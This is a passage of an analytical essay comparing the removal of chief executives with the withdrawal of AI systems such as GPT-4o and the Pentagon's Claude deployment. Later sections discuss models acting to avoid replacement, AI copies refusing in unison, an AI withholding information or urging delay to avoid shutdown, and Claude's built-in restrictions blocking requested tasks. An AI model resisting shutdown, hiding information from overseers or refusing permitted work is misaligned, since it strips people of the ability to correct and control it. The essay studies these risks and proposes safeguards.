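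Some former leaders take the job back. Howard Schultz stepped down as chief executive of Starbucks in 2000 but stayed on as chairman. In February 2007 he bypassed the chief executive, Jim Donald, and warned senior executives in a memo that the company was damaging its brand. He was chief executive again within about a year. Yermack left 16 similar cases out of his draft because the old leader had remained a highly paid officer, usually as chairman. Most involved founders, and several later returned as chief executive because they were unhappy with their successors.

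Quigley and Hambrick suggest that if a board wants the old leader's advice, it should hire him as a consultant for about six months. He could then answer the new leader's questions without having a vote on decisions.

### Terms that make an exit last

A leader who has agreed to go has less reason to call for a revolt, so a settlement lowers the immediate chance of a walkout. But it may leave him able to cause one later. Suppose dismissing him has a 10 percent chance of causing a walkout. A settlement cuts this to 3 percent, but there is a one in five chance that he later tries to return, and half of such attempts would cause a walkout. The total risk is then almost 13 percent, so dismissal would have been safer. If the settlement also takes away his votes and board seat, and this lowers the chance of a later attempt to one in twenty, the total risk falls to about 5 percent.

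Negotiating also gives the leader warning. Kalanick knew that Uber's directors planned to limit his power, and he had time to appoint two more directors before the vote. A board can reduce this danger by settling the leader's departure and remaining powers in one agreement, but it may not have time to negotiate both. Uber's investors wanted Kalanick out immediately, so they had to negotiate over his votes after he resigned.

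It also matters which side keeps its promises first. At Uber, by Benchmark's account, Kalanick resigned but then failed to sign the amendments he had promised. At WeWork, Neumann gave up his posts and SoftBank then refused to buy his shares. A board can protect itself by withholding payment until the leader has signed over his votes and seats. The leader will want protection too, such as a third party holding the money until both sides have done what they agreed.

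Limits on a leader's return also need somebody outside the board to enforce them. OpenAI's settlement in November 2023 kept Sam Altman off the board, but the new directors let him back on within four months. Tesla's directors could not have restored Musk as chairman early, because his three-year ban from that role was part of an agreement with the SEC.

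## What happened when AI systems that people relied on were withdrawn

Uber's directors had to bargain with Travis Kalanick over his votes and board seats. A company can withdraw an AI system without bargaining with it, but the people who rely on the system may object strongly enough to change the decision. The best-documented cases concern GPT-4o, which OpenAI offered in ChatGPT, and Anthropic's Claude, which the US Defense Department used.

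| Withdrawal | Who had the right | Who depended on the system | Who objected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | OpenAI, as provider | ChatGPT users | Users, many of them paying | Reversed for paying users, reportedly within a day |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | OpenAI, as provider | The few users who still chose it | Some of those users | Held |
| Claude, 2026 | The Defense Department, as customer | Military staff and contractors | Anthropic, in court | Complete after about seven months |

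### GPT-4o returns within days

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. It reversed the decision within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked for the old model, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) later said that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work to another model and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

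The company backed down faster than its board had in the staff revolt of 2023, but it conceded much less. GPT-5 stayed in place, nobody had to resign, and OpenAI only had to keep one more model running for its subscribers. The reversal is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI could not have held out. It may have decided that what it would save by dropping the model was not worth a fight with paying customers.

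Users had several reasons to protest. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts from the #Keep4o campaign. In 27 percent of them, people expressed an attachment to the model, for example as a companion. Fewer than a quarter of those posts also described depending on it for work. Many paying customers objected to losing the choice of model, whatever they thought of GPT-5. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one wrote.

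*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) covers far more posts, about 57,000 that the researchers could sort by theme. About 11 percent dealt with collective action and another 10 percent with users' rights and AI governance, including how much power a provider should have to change a model. So some protesters questioned OpenAI's right to withdraw GPT-4o as well as its judgment. Neither study can show how common these views were among ChatGPT users in general, because people who didn't mind the change had little reason to post.

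The protesters, who called GPT-4o's successors "cold", "robotic" and "soulless", may also have overestimated what they were losing. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested several generations of OpenAI's models and concluded that their empathy had not changed. If that is right, GPT-4o was less indispensable than its users believed, at least for empathy. But a test of a model's replies cannot measure everything that months of conversation meant to its users. Some users had more practical complaints. In *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which collected reactions in Japanese and English, one English-speaking user wrote that the new version struggled with reasoning and sometimes contradicted itself.

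The empathy study also cites a researcher who saw the attachment itself as a safety problem. A developer that trains a model to respond warmly to people's emotions may then have users who fight the model's removal. In Shleifer and Vishny's theory, managers deliberately make themselves hard to replace, but a model could become hard to replace without anyone intending it, because people like talking to it. If its successor would serve them just as well, their attachment protects the model the way entrenchment protects a chief executive.

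### Why the second withdrawal held

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and this time it kept to the decision. Its main reasons were that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had better personalities and let users adjust qualities such as warmth, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

The 0.1 percent figure probably understates how many people cared, because OpenAI had brought the model back only for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). If the figure refers to all ChatGPT users, and a tenth of them paid, then 1 percent of subscribers were still choosing GPT-4o every day. Even that would be few enough for OpenAI to accept losing some of them.

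OpenAI had also given its users time to adjust. In August they lost GPT-4o on the day its replacement arrived. By February they had used the GPT-5 models for six months, and the company had changed those models in response to their complaints. Market Basket's staff had similar time in 2025, between Arthur T. Demoulas's suspension and his dismissal. In the terms of the earlier comparison, OpenAI had raised the value of the successor (S) and reduced the number of people the change would hurt.

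The most determined users could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, the service that lets programmers build a model into their own software. Three days before the retirement, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that some users were already building their own versions. Having an alternative usually strengthens a protest, but this one may have weakened it, because users who could rebuild GPT-4o had less need to persuade OpenAI to keep it. But GPT-4o had also stayed in the API during the first withdrawal, in August, so its availability there cannot by itself explain why only the second withdrawal lasted.

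The other conditions all changed between August and February, so we cannot tell from the two withdrawals which condition mattered most. OpenAI may also have been more determined the second time because it had already seen how users would react.

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.1, o4-mini and the first GPT-5 models from ChatGPT on the same day as GPT-4o. *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* records that GPT-5.1 followed on 11 March, less than four weeks later. Anyone who had switched to GPT-5.1 because OpenAI recommended its improvements then had to switch again. Organisations, by contrast, can turn on older models for a limited period while they adapt their work, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*.

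### The Pentagon takes seven months to drop Claude

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was by contrast a customer, so it could stop using Claude but could not change Anthropic's terms of supply. Until early 2026, Anthropic was the only company of its kind approved for classified military systems, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The department used Claude to analyse intelligence through Maven, a system supplied by the data company Palantir.

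Anthropic's contract barred using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic refused two days later, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion. On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology but gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out.

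That weekend the United States attacked Iran. Two sources told CBS News that the military had used Claude in the attack and was still using it afterwards, though *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military* does not describe exactly how. This was consistent with the president's order, because the six months it allowed had only just begun. It also suggests why he allowed them, since a commander about to go to war has good reason not to replace a working intelligence system first.

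On 6 March the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, ordered staff to remove Claude as soon as practical and within 180 days. Her memo covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, and gave contractors the same 180 days to stop using Anthropic's products on the department's work. Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) reported that the memo allowed exemptions for critical national security work "in rare and extraordinary circumstances". Only Davies could grant one, according to CBS News. Requiring a senior official's approval makes it harder for individual units to keep a system indefinitely by claiming to be a special case.

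Some contractors moved much faster. Within days, an investor in defence start-ups said that ten of his companies had stopped using Claude for defence work and were replacing it (Capital Brief, *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*). The risk of losing their contracts gave them a strong reason to hurry, and they may also have had less to replace than the department did.

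The department's deadline slipped twice. The president's six months would have ended on 27 August, but the 180 days in the March memo ran until 2 September. Breaking Defense (2026) obtained a second memo, dated 2 April, that restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to 29 September. The total delay was only about a month, but it suggests that officials found the task harder than the president had assumed or were in less of a hurry.

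Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models by 10 September. He told reporters that the Maven work had moved "months ago". In early October, BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools.

### How much the Pentagon lost

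Michael said the change had "been great", and that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude. He had helped carry out the policy, so he had an interest in calling it a success. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, also quotes an anonymous official who paid for Claude at home and could do in 20 minutes there what took four hours on government systems. But much of that gap arose because the government systems did not let the official build AI agents or connect the model to email. Neither remark is a proper test of Claude against its replacements.

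The department could find substitutes because several companies were selling similar models. Google and OpenAI already had contracts to supply the military with AI tools, as PBS noted when the president gave his order. But their models were not yet running on the classified systems that mattered most, so no successor was ready. In the terms used for chief executives, the cost of the change (c) was probably a bigger obstacle than any lasting gap between Claude and the alternatives. A board in this position can dismiss its leader, provided it doesn't need a replacement immediately.

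Michael similarly said the Pentagon's reliance on a single model had been a mistake even apart from the dispute with Anthropic, because that model might have fallen behind its rivals. With several models in use, the department can drop one without stopping the work that depends on it. This protection is weaker if each model does a different job, because staff would have to move the dropped model's job to a model that has never done it.

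### What the courts decided

Anthropic went to court, mostly over how the government had treated it. Hegseth had used two laws to declare the company a risk to the military's supply chain, which threatened its business with other customers. On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that she found no meaningful threat to national security in its products. According to Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, her order blocked the wider measures but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier.

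A month later, on 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington rejected Anthropic's challenge under the other law by two votes to one. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. It noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Anthropic's restrictions limited how customers could use Claude but did not stop the department from removing it.

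On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, written on 20 November, Morse (2026) expected the court to agree. A win for Anthropic could lift the remaining exclusion but would not by itself make the Pentagon a customer again.

The department's right to stop using Claude was therefore the least disputed part of the affair, much like a board's right to dismiss an executive. The department still took about seven months to exercise that right in full, and it needed Claude to keep working during that time. The episode is an imperfect guide to revoking an AI's authority, because the supplier was also a party to a political and legal dispute. A government that only wanted a better model might have taken longer because it had less reason to hurry, or finished sooner because nobody was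 fighting it in court.

### Making retirement easier to accept

Before this dispute, Anthropic had promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025) to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retiring it and record any preferences the model expresses, but it did not commit to acting on them.

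Anthropic gave several reasons. Some users value a particular model even when a newer one is more capable, and researchers want to compare old models with new ones. In some tests, models have acted to avoid being replaced. The company also thinks models might have interests of their own that matter morally, though it calls this the most speculative of its reasons.

A company that keeps a model's weights can reverse its withdrawal. If it isn't sure whether the model is dangerous, it can remove it quickly and restore it if the fear proves mistaken. But users know that the company could bring the model back, so they have more reason to campaign for its return. A board faces a similar problem when a former chief executive remains available to return.

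Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to all paying users of its chatbot, and to programmers on request. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that many users and researchers found it especially compelling. In its retirement interview, the model expressed an interest in sharing its "musings", so the company gave it a newsletter, which staff review and post. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* was more sceptical.

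The model was only partly withdrawn, and the people most attached to it kept access. Anthropic did not promise to do the same for other models, because the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to their number. If it makes exceptions mainly for the models people love most, users may learn that strong attachment to a model helps keep it available. Boards create a similar incentive when they pay the most to the leaders who could do the most damage.

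### Nobody has yet withdrawn an AI that was in charge

In the two main cases, all the pressure to reverse or delay the withdrawal came from people and institutions. Users campaigned for GPT-4o, and Anthropic sued over the treatment of Claude. Unlike Altman and Demoulas, neither system organised its supporters or negotiated terms.

The systems also had little authority to lose. GPT-4o gave its users advice and company, but the users decided whether to follow the advice. Claude helped military staff analyse intelligence, and Hegseth and Davies could order its removal without its cooperation. No AI system withdrawn so far ran an organisation, so these cases cannot show what would happen if the people revoking an AI's authority depended on that AI to report on the organisation and carry out their orders.

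## From executives to AI: which lessons carry over

There are no cases yet of removing an AI that runs an organisation, so advice on how to do it has to come partly from experience with people. This is an argument from analogy, in which we infer that two things probably share a feature because they share others. The inference is only as good as the link between that feature and the others. For example, boards hesitate to dismiss a leader when the staff might walk out. That lesson applies to AI only if somebody could do something like walking out.

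The earlier dismissal comparison has four separate parts: the successor's value, the cost of the change, the risk of a walkout, and the harm of making no change. An AI delegate resembles a chief executive much more closely on some of these than on others.

### Contracts, rewards and a vase

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the contracts that guide employees with the reward functions that guide AI systems by scoring what they do. Nobody can write a contract that covers everything an executive might face, and designers have the same trouble with reward functions. When OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, the system scored highly by circling the targets and never finished the race.

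People fill gaps in their contracts with common sense. Someone hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase in her path, even though her contract does not mention vases. If she broke it, she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will ignore the vase. Today's language models have learned from human writing that people care about their vases, but this does not guarantee that the models will act accordingly.

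Contracts often leave gaps about what happens when a job ends. A departing finance chief normally hands over the passwords and explains the half-finished deals, partly to protect her reputation. An AI delegate has no career to protect, so the people who give it authority should spell out the handover in advance. They may also need to reward it for keeping its work easy to take over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite research showing that strong rewards for easily measured work can draw effort away from work that is harder to measure. An AI rewarded only for fast purchasing may leave records that nobody else can follow, like the secretary's filing system in Shleifer and Vishny's example.

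An executive also arrives with interests of his own, whereas designers choose an AI's goals, so in principle the AI has nothing to bargain for. But if the goals it has learned differ from what people want, it may act against their wishes. In most systems this only means exploiting a badly written reward, as the boat racer did, and such a system would not resist being replaced. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treated systems that resist shutdown or manipulate people as speculative in 2018. Anthropic has since reported tests in which models acted to avoid replacement, which makes the comparison with an ambitious executive more plausible now.

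### Successors and the cost of switching

An organisation that removes an AI delegate can often replace it the same day by going back to an earlier version or switching to a rival's model. Of the four tests for an executive's successor, willingness is mostly irrelevant because a model does not have to agree to serve, but competence and acceptance by the staff still matter.

Suppose a retailer's AI receives 1,000 orders a day, completes 980 and passes 20 to the staff. The previous version would complete 900, only about 8 percent fewer, and pass on 100. The staff can handle at most 40 a day, so 60 orders a day would pile up if the retailer went back to the previous version. That version's value as a replacement therefore depends on how many capable people the retailer has kept.

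A successor may also share the fault that led to the removal. When a board dismisses a dishonest chief executive, his deputy may well be honest. But if an organisation removes a model for concealing its mistakes, another copy will also conceal mistakes, and an earlier version from the same developer might too. A model from another developer is safer, though developers who use similar data and methods may produce models with similar faults.

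Switching can be slow even when good substitutes are available, as the Pentagon found with Claude. *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella, October 2026) proposes a way to make it faster. Nadella wants organisations to separate the model from the "harness", the software that organises its work, and to keep control of what the model can reach and do. An organisation that owns the harness can replace the model without replacing the rest of the system. He also argues that no important result should depend on a single model. Microsoft, which he runs, sells software for managing AI systems and would gain if customers took this advice, but the Pentagon's experience supports it.

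An organisation can also test an AI's replacement far more thoroughly than a board can test a chief executive's. If the AI handles orders, for example, the organisation can give both models last month's orders and compare the results, then move 5 percent of new orders to the replacement, and later the rest. A board cannot have two people run the same company for the same month. Testing works best when mistakes show up quickly. A retailer whose AI chooses sites for new shops may have to wait years to learn which model chose better.

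### Walkouts by users, staff and other agents

Users can campaign for an AI much as employees campaign for a leader, and OpenAI gave in to them over GPT-4o in August 2025. Staff who have relied on an AI for years present a different problem, because they may be willing to work without it but no longer know how. Market Basket's drivers, by contrast, knew how to deliver food in 2014 and refused to do it. A board can sometimes persuade employees not to leave, but persuasion won't restore lost skills. If the skills are gone, removing the AI will almost certainly disrupt the work, so that loss belongs in the cost of the change (c), not the chance of a walkout (p).

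Some employees might be glad to see the AI go, especially if it had taken over work they enjoyed. So an organisation that revokes an AI's authority could face less protest than a board that dismisses an executive, and still suffer more disruption.

Other AI agents could stop working too, even if they have no loyalty to the one removed. If a purchasing agent needs a sales forecast each morning, it will stop or start guessing once the forecasting agent is gone. The organisation can find such dependencies in advance by tracing which agents use which outputs.

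A deliberate refusal by AI agents is more speculative, but it would probably follow a different pattern from a human revolt. Suppose each of ten human deputies has a 5 percent chance of refusing to work under a new leader. If they decide independently, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one refuses and almost no chance that all ten do. Ten copies of one model that always respond alike would all refuse 5 percent of the time and all comply otherwise. The copies would not need to gather signatures on a letter to act together, so their overseers might get no warning.

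Microsoft addressed this risk in a draft code of conduct for its models, published on 14 September 2026. According to *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026), any AI system that a model hands work to must obey shutdown instructions and stay within safety limits at least as strict as the model's own.

### Who else could run the model

An AI has no legal right to leave for a rival, but other people may want to run it. When the Pentagon dropped Claude, Anthropic kept the model and its other customers. Anyone with enough computing power can run a model whose developer has published its weights. This option to go elsewhere belongs to users and suppliers, and it can weaken a campaign to reinstate a model, as it may have done with GPT-4o.

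After an organisation removes a model, copies may keep running elsewhere. How much this matters depends on why the organisation removed it. A retailer that only wanted fewer mistaken orders can ignore the other copies, but if the model is dangerous, removing it from one organisation achieves little.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also consider an AI that might itself have to be "bought out". Changing an executive's contract usually means paying for his consent, and the old contract sets the starting point for the bargaining. Suppose a warehouse AI scores 10 a day on its current goal, and its owners want to give it a new goal that would lower that score to 6. The designers could add a bonus for accepting the change, to make up for the loss of 4. But the AI would still do better by resisting the change if the bonus were 3, and by provoking it if the bonus were 5. The designers would have to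 set the right bonus before anyone had thought of the change.

The researchers whom Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite were not optimistic that designers could build powerful systems that would neither resist such changes nor manipulate people over them. A more hopeful approach leaves the AI uncertain about what people want, so that it treats a correction as useful information. This would remove the need for a bribe, but only while the AI remained uncertain.

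### What the overseers know

An organisation can record every order its AI places, whereas a board has no full record of its chief executive's conversations. Nadella wants each important action an AI takes to leave human-readable evidence that nobody can alter, so that people can work out what happened without relying on the model's account.

Somebody still has to read the records. At three minutes an order, checking 1,000 orders a day would take 50 hours of staff time. Checking a random 50 would take two and a half hours. If five of each day's 1,000 orders are improper, the staff would have about a 23 percent chance of seeing at least one of them in a day, and a 92 percent chance over ten days. This assumes that they would recognise an improper order, which is less likely if the AI understands the business better than they do. A second AI could check the first, but Nadella warns that this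 may produce "nested black boxes", with one opaque model monitoring another.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal can overrule an agent only if the principal has the necessary information. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that a strategic AI might therefore withhold the information people would need to switch it off. They suggest watching when it asks for help. An AI that shares its overseers' goals loses less by asking than one with different goals, because its overseers would probably choose what it would have chosen. But an AI could ask often about stationery and never about the choice of main supplier, so what it asks about is more revealing than how often it asks.

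### The case that revocation is easier

The best argument that an AI's authority is easier to revoke than an executive's is that an organisation can practise doing it. A board cannot dismiss its chief executive temporarily to find out who else would resign, but an organisation can switch its AI off for an hour at a quiet time, repair whatever breaks and later try a whole day.

An AI also lacks much of what protects executives. It owns no shares, has no employment contract and holds no seat on the board. Directors who dismiss an executive have to confront somebody they know. Managers who remove an AI do not, though those who chose the system may still hate to admit a mistake. Taking away some of an AI's powers is also simpler, because it will not resign in anger and take engineers with it, as an executive might.

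Developers can also try to train models to accept removal. Microsoft's draft code of conduct would bar its models from resisting correction, modification or complete shutdown by authorised people, and from expanding their own goals. It would treat any breach as a failure, which is meant to stop models from going to dangerous lengths to finish a task, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026).

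This code is a proposal that Microsoft intends to revise and use from 2027, so there are no results yet. Even if the training works perfectly, it will deal only with resistance from the AI and not with pressure from other people, which a board's legal right to remove an officer doesn't address either. If enough people insisted on having a perfectly obedient AI back, its overseers could be in the same position as OpenAI's directors in 2023.

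### The case that it is harder

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and government without any sudden advance in AI. Ordinary people have had some influence because governments have needed them to work, pay taxes and fight, and companies have needed them as workers and customers. If AI takes over more and more of the work, they could lose that influence even if no AI ever tries to seize power.

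Revocation would then be hard because no organisation could afford to be the first to give up its AI. Suppose AI lets every firm in an industry cut its costs by 20 percent, and competition forces them to pass the savings on to customers. A firm that gives up its AI must charge more than its rivals or lose money. Each firm might prefer that they all keep the ability to work without AI, but none can afford to maintain that ability alone.

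Lost skills make this worse. A hospital that drops its AI can recruit people from other hospitals, unless they all stopped training people years ago. Sauvagnat and Schivardi found a small-scale version of this problem in parts of Italy where executives were scarce. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes how smaller disruptions could accumulate, gradually weakening a society until one critical event causes a catastrophe. A fault in an AI that everyone needs and nobody can switch off might be such an event.

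The AI might also persuade its managers not to remove it. OpenAI's directors could plan Sam Altman's dismissal in secret, but managers who use an AI to read their email and draft their papers could not easily plan its removal without its knowledge. The AI might then give excellent reasons for delay, which would be hard to reject because some of them could be right.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios like that of Kulveit and colleagues for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. Dependence would take years to spread, and voters, workers and governments could react in that time. Weber's argument about slaves also applies, since being needed does not by itself give an AI power over anyone. But dependence can prevent revocation even when the AI has no power, just as a town cannot switch off its only water pump.

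For a single organisation that can choose between rival models, the evidence suggests that revoking an AI's authority is easier than dismissing an executive. OpenAI eventually withdrew GPT-4o, and the Pentagon eventually dropped Claude. The case that revocation is harder rests on argument, because no economy yet depends on AI to function. But the advantages that make revocation easier depend on organisations paying for spare models, trained staff and practice shutdowns. Organisations that stop paying will move towards the situation that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

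### When staff and investors overrule the board

Boards are sometimes wrong, so it isn't obvious that they should always be able to enforce their decisions. OpenAI's directors had prepared their case poorly and answered to no shareholders, so the staff's threat to leave was one of the few checks on them.

The argument that the reversal was a failure starts from that board's purpose. The Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that OpenAI and Anthropic gave their boards unusually wide discretion to counterbalance the pressure for profit. The article says that Altman returned because of Microsoft, an investor and supplier, and an "irreplaceable labor force". Both had money at stake, and the board was there to resist financial pressure of that kind. According to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, the law professor Roberto Tallarita concluded in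 the Harvard Business Review in December 2023 that conventional corporate governance was ill-equipped for AI.

Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, note that AI safety was the rationale offered for dismissing Altman. If safety was the real reason, the reversal looks worse, because people with shares to sell overrode a safety decision. But the directors' own testimony put more weight on doubts about Altman's honesty and on his resistance to oversight. A week after his return, experts on boards told Fortune (2023) that they were not entirely convinced by the new board.

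The value of such overrides depends on how reliably they reverse bad decisions and leave sound ones in place. Suppose boards make 100 dismissals, of which 30 are mistakes. If staff overturn 60 percent of the mistakes and 40 percent of the sound decisions, they reverse 18 mistakes and 28 sound decisions, doing more harm than good. If they overturn only 10 percent of the sound decisions, they still reverse 18 mistakes but only 7 sound decisions, and are a useful check.

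OpenAI's employees were probably not very good judges of whether Altman should be dismissed, since most did not know the case against him and many had shares to sell. But they could reasonably object to a dismissal that nobody would explain. A better arrangement would let employees force an explanation or an outside review without letting them decide the result.

AI could weaken this check. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that leaders who want to seize power have always needed many people to cooperate, and that AI systems could replace those people. If AI had done most of OpenAI's research in 2023, a letter from 745 employees would have been a much weaker threat. The board or Altman, whichever controlled the AI, could have ignored the letter.

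A model that accepts shutdown by authorised people therefore solves only part of the problem, because somebody has to decide who is authorised. A chief executive who alone could switch the company's AI systems on and off would be very hard to dismiss. The board should hold that power and require several people to agree before anyone widens an AI's authority. Stopping an AI should require fewer people, since a mistaken stop is usually easier to undo than a mistaken grant of authority.

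For an AI, a useful override would let people who depend on the system appeal to a separate panel to restore it. The panel could consider the AI's own account of its actions as evidence. British directors have a similar right to be heard before shareholders vote on removing them. They keep their posts until the vote, but an AI suspected of doing harm should stay off, or keep only harmless duties, until the panel decides.

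### Conditions for a grant that can be taken back

An organisation can revoke an AI's authority in practice only if something else can take over before the AI's absence causes serious harm. Suppose a hospital's AI assigns beds, patients would be in danger after four hours without it, and staff need two days to take over. The manager can switch the AI off, but not safely. The hospital can train people to take over within four hours, or keep a simpler system that lets it safely go longer without the AI. Until it does one of these, it should not give the AI sole charge of the beds.

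The following conditions would help an organisation meet that test. The evidence for them varies a good deal.

| Condition | Main support | Type of support |
|---|---|---|
| Another developer's model, or trained staff, can take over on the same systems | The Pentagon's slow replacement of Claude; boards with a visible successor | Evidence from AI and from companies |
| Users get notice and time with an alternative before a routine withdrawal | The two withdrawals of GPT-4o | Evidence from AI, but only two cases |
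| The organisation regularly practises working without the AI | Market Basket ran for three months without its leader before dismissing him | Analogy |
| People control the AI's permissions and records from outside the model | Established security practice; boards that depend on their chief executive for information | Engineering practice and analogy |
| The AI's powers are listed, limited and end unless somebody renews them | Directors' reluctance to dismiss | Analogy |
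| The AI and any agents under it accept shutdown | Microsoft's draft code | Proposal |
| A separate panel can review a revocation while the AI stays off | OpenAI's reversal; the British right to a hearing | Analogy |
| No industry depends on a single model | Gradual disempowerment; scarce executives in Italy | Argument and analogy |

Expiry dates deserve more attention. A chief executive stays until the board acts, so directors' doubts and awkward friendships make dismissal less likely. If an AI's authority expires every six months, someone has to make the case for renewing it. Renewal can become a formality, so the AI's managers should first have to show that the last practice shutdown worked.

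They also need to know what they are renewing. *Treat your AI models as insider risk* (Neely, 2026) compares an AI with a brilliant bank analyst, who does not get signing rights on the treasury account just for being brilliant. Banks keep a register of who may approve what. Neely, who advises companies, observes that most organisations using AI have no such list. An entry for the retailer's AI might allow orders up to £5,000 from approved suppliers until 30 June, and name the person who can stop it and the model that would take over.

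Notice helps with a routine withdrawal but can be dangerous in an emergency. If the AI may be doing serious harm, the organisation should stop it first and explain afterwards. The organisation can make a sudden shutdown more acceptable by telling users in advance that one may happen and what they will be able to use instead.

All of this costs money, and the benefit is easy to overlook. Suppose removing an AI would cost a company 60 without a working fallback and 10 with one, and the chance of having to remove it is 5 percent a year. The fallback saves 2.5 a year on average, so it is worth having at a cost of 2 a year. But it will go unused in 19 years out of 20 and look like waste, and a manager who has to cut costs will be tempted to drop it.

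A company can guard against this by tying the AI's authority to the results of the practice shutdowns. If the retailer's staff can no longer keep up with orders when the AI is off, the company lowers the AI's spending limit until they can. A manager who wants to save money on the fallback then has to give up some of what the AI does.
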